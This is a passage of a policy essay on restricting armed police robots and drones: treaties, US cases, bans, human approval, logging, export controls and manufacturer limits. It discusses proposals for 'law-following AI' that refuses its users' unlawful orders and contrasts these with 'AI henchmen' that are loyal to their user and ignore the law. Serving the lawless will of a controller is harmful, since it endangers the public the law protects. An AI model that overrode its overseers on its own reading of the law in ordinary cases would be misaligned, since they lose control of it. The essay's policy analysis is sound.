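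Isaacs and colleagues are sometimes close to this camp, because they propose rules for cities that decide to arm robots. But they reject autonomous police weapons completely and see a strong case against arming police robots at all. If a city does so anyway, they suggest four conditions:

- operators must try hard to calm the situation, since they are not in danger themselves
- lawmakers should consider allowing force only where it replaces more lethal force
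- the weapon should stay locked until a supervisor has approved its use
- an independent body should publicly review every use

The second condition would rule out most gas drones at protests. General Comment 37 forbids police from using firearms simply to disperse a crowd, so a drone that drops gas to clear a square is not a substitute for shooting that would have been lawful.

With a locked weapon, the machine could fire only if both the operator and the supervisor agreed, so either could stop it by refusing to obey an order to fire.

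Isaacs and colleagues also distinguish between rules that restrict police and rules that give them extra freedom. Restrictions should usually apply to robots too, since an unjustified arrest does the same harm whether an officer or a robot makes it. Many of the freedoms exist because officers face danger, so robots should not automatically receive them. An officer may be entitled to use force against a man throwing bricks at him, but a man throwing bricks at a drone is damaging property, and the police should not be able to claim that the drone acted in self-defence.

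Courts may still make it hard for victims to get compensation. American police officers have "qualified immunity", which protects them from lawsuits unless they have violated a clearly established right. In one case, police released a dog on a man who was sitting with his hands raised. An earlier ruling had barred police from releasing a dog on someone lying down, but the court decided that this ruling did not clearly establish the sitting man's right. Every new robot would give police a chance to argue that no earlier case was similar enough.

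### Arms treaties that leave out riots

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members extended it to civil wars in 2001, but the amended text explicitly excludes riots. A new agreement under this treaty could therefore ban an autonomous drone on a battlefield without preventing police from flying the same model over a protest.

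The talks also require consensus, so a few governments can block an agreement. In December 2021, participating governments failed to agree on a way forward, with countries including the United States, Russia and Israel holding that the existing laws of war were sufficient. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority, voted 166 to 3 for further consultations in New York. The UN secretary-general had called for a binding treaty by 2026. As of December 2026, no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force.

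The General Assembly could include policing in a treaty on autonomous weapons if enough governments wanted to. Chengeta and Manyatera (2026), in *Examining the jus ad bellum*, call for comprehensive governance of these weapons that spans the laws of war and human rights law. A treaty that covered policing would be harder to negotiate, because governments dislike outside control of their police even more than of their armies.

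The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly bars its members from using riot-control agents such as tear gas "as a method of warfare" but allows them for law enforcement, including domestic riot control. Police can therefore usually drop tear gas from a drone onto a crowd without breaking the treaty, although a soldier who dropped the same canister into an enemy trench would break it.

The difference exists because a soldier who sees gas coming towards him cannot tell whether it is lethal, and his side might retaliate with something worse. Protesters seldom have chemical weapons. The convention also requires the types and quantities of a chemical to suit the permitted purpose. In principle, this could rule out a machine that flooded a whole stadium with gas, but members have not agreed on which devices it would prohibit.

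### Dallas, San Francisco and American rules

On 7 July 2016, a gunman killed five police officers and wounded others at the end of a protest march in Dallas. After negotiations broke down, police attached explosives to a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to the gunman and detonated them, killing him. A grand jury later declined to charge the officers. Police directed the robot throughout, so the case is of little use for judging autonomous robots.

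The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, opposes armed police robots even in such a case. It argues that police receive new equipment for extreme emergencies and end up using it at protests. One of its examples is a device that tracks phones by imitating a mobile phone mast. The device began as a battlefield tool, and American police later used it to find a man who had stolen $57 worth of food.

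San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted on police robots in 2022 because a California law requires police to get local politicians' approval for military equipment, including robots. Aaron Peskin, a member of the board, had added a sentence to the draft policy that banned robots from using force against anyone. The police crossed it out and asked for permission to kill with robots when lives were at imminent risk and that risk outweighed other options. The board approved an amended version, then backed down because of the backlash.

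Police elsewhere have avoided such a debate. Isaacs and colleagues report that New York's police bought robots with money seized from suspects, so they did not need the city council's approval.

American rules are stricter for drones than for ground robots. Since 2018, federal law has banned flying a drone armed with a dangerous weapon without the Federal Aviation Administration's permission. Isaacs and colleagues counted twenty states with laws on police drones in 2023, but only seven of these addressed weapons. They found almost no rules on police ground robots, although legislators had proposed some in New York, California and Rhode Island.

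A state ban on arming police drones may not cover the weapons used at protests. North Dakota's 2015 law prohibits lethal weapons on police drones but not tear gas or electric-shock devices. The federal ban depends on an agency that answers to the president, so it would be a weak obstacle to a president who wanted armed drones.

### Bans on arming police robots

The best argument for banning armed police robots is that a ban keeps a new president from inheriting a working fleet that he could use in his first week. If he intended to crush his opponents, he could still repeal or ignore the ban, but he would then have to buy robots, train people to run them and find somewhere to repair them, which would give his opponents time to organise.

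The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) wants to ban all weapons, including tear gas, on police robots and drones, whether they are autonomous or remotely controlled. This would be easier to enforce than a ban on autonomous weapons alone, because inspectors can see a gas launcher but can't see how much of the decision to fire it the software makes. A manufacturer could also make a remotely controlled drone fully autonomous with a software update.

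However, a ban could not easily keep simple gas drones from a determined police force. The Chandigarh drone used little more than a clamp holding a single grenade. Robot squads that could arrest people on their own would need specialised hardware and years of testing, so a ban would delay them much longer.

### A required human decision

Many proposals would let police use machines but require a person to approve each use of force. This preserves the chance that somebody will refuse, but only if the person has enough time and information to decide. Suppose one supervisor watches twenty machines, as in the staffing estimates for Du's squad, and each machine proposes a target once a minute. She has three seconds for each decision and will probably approve nearly everything.

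Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* suggests limiting how much autonomous force any one person can command, requiring several people to authorise its use, and geofencing, which means programming a machine to work only in certain places. The US military's rules on autonomous weapons come from a Defense Department directive that the government could withdraw at any time, so Forethought wants more work on rules that would make it harder to use such weapons against domestic opponents.

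Limiting how many machines each commander may control would bring back some of the people that automation removes. Suppose each may control only 20 of a government's 200 machines, and clearing a square takes seven of the ten commanders. If each obeys with probability 0.5, independently of the others, the operation succeeds 17 per cent of the time, the same as with ten human units. But if the ruler finds ten who each obey with probability 0.95, it succeeds more than 99 per cent of the time. The limit would protect protesters much better if the law also prevented the ruler from choosing all ten, for example by letting courts or regional governments appoint some.

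Oversight bodies could also receive a record of every order and every use of force. Forethought proposes that the US government log its use of AI comprehensively and treat the logs as official records. A ruler in full control could stop the records from being sent, but an officer unsure whether the ruler would stay in power might hesitate to give an order if a court would receive a record of it.

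### Export controls and manufacturers' limits

Export controls could use foreign suppliers' leverage over governments that import riot robots. UN Human Rights wants governments to approve transfers of less-lethal weapons only after checking whether the recipient would use them to violate rights such as peaceful assembly. This check should cover both sales and gifts, including the drones Albania reportedly received from partner police forces. The European Union already bans the export of spiked batons and requires licences for some devices that spread irritants over a wide area.

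These controls work badly for ordinary commercial drones, which farmers and film crews also buy. They could work better for advanced processors and for software that identifies people in a crowd, because fewer companies make them. But one willing supplier can be enough to defeat the controls, and Nexwise, the maker of the net-firing robot dog, already sells abroad. China could also supply its own police whatever other countries decided.

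Manufacturers can also set limits. In 2022, Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots and to review what customers planned to do with them. Isaacs and colleagues would go further and require companies to vet police customers and to be able to disable robots that police misuse. This would give protesters some protection, but it would also let the company, or a hacker who broke into its systems, shut down a country's police robots, so a cautious government would refuse to buy them on those terms.

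A dispute in early 2026 tested how far a supplier can restrict a government's use of its technology. Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department insisted on being able to use them for any lawful purpose. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with defence contractors. Anthropic sued. Its competitor OpenAI signed an agreement with the department that OpenAI said contained similar limits.

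A supplier can refuse, but a government can penalize it for refusing and look for another supplier. Companies may also be unable to tell whether officials are respecting the limits. According to Forethought, government contracts often bar companies from keeping any data about how officials use their models.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

In 2025, the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed "law-following AI", meaning systems that refuse to break the law even when their users order them to. They contrasted it with "AI henchmen", which would be loyal to their user and ignore the law.

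Forethought supports the idea but lists questions its advocates still have to answer, including which laws an AI system should follow, how it should decide whether an action is likely to be illegal, and when it should be legally required to follow those laws.

South Korea's martial law in December 2024 shows how hard these questions could be. The decree banned demonstrations and all political activity, including the National Assembly's. According to Forethought, several military commanders refused orders during the crisis. The Assembly voted to lift martial law within hours, and President Yoon complied. In April 2025, the Constitutional Court ruled that he had violated the constitution and removed him from office.

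Suppose law-following robots had received the order to clear the Assembly. If they treated the president's decree as valid law, they would have gone in. To refuse, they would have had to conclude within minutes that the decree was unconstitutional, a question the court ruled on four months later. Designers could instead tell them never to use force when an order's legality is in doubt. This would have protected the Assembly, but lawyers can raise doubts about almost any order, so the same robots might stand by while a mob attacked a courthouse.

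Narrower rules would be easier to follow. A robot could have a fixed rule against entering parliament or using force on anyone who is sitting down. Forethought suggests that, at a minimum, AI systems should not help undermine the constitutional order, though it acknowledges that this is difficult to assess.

Whoever writes and updates these rules largely controls the robots. If the interior ministry does, the president can ban all protests by decree, and within hours the robots will be programmed to treat dispersing them as lawful. If the manufacturer does, the company can overrule an elected government. If nobody can change the rules, the robots will go on enforcing restrictions after parliament has repealed them.

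One solution is to require the ministry, parliament and the highest court to approve every change to the robots' software, and to delay each change for a few weeks so that the public can object. This could work where the court is independent. But where the ruler has already appointed the judges, they will approve whatever he sends them. He could also have the robots' refusals to follow certain orders removed. Human officers have to interpret the law too, but a ruler cannot change how all of them interpret it with a single software update.
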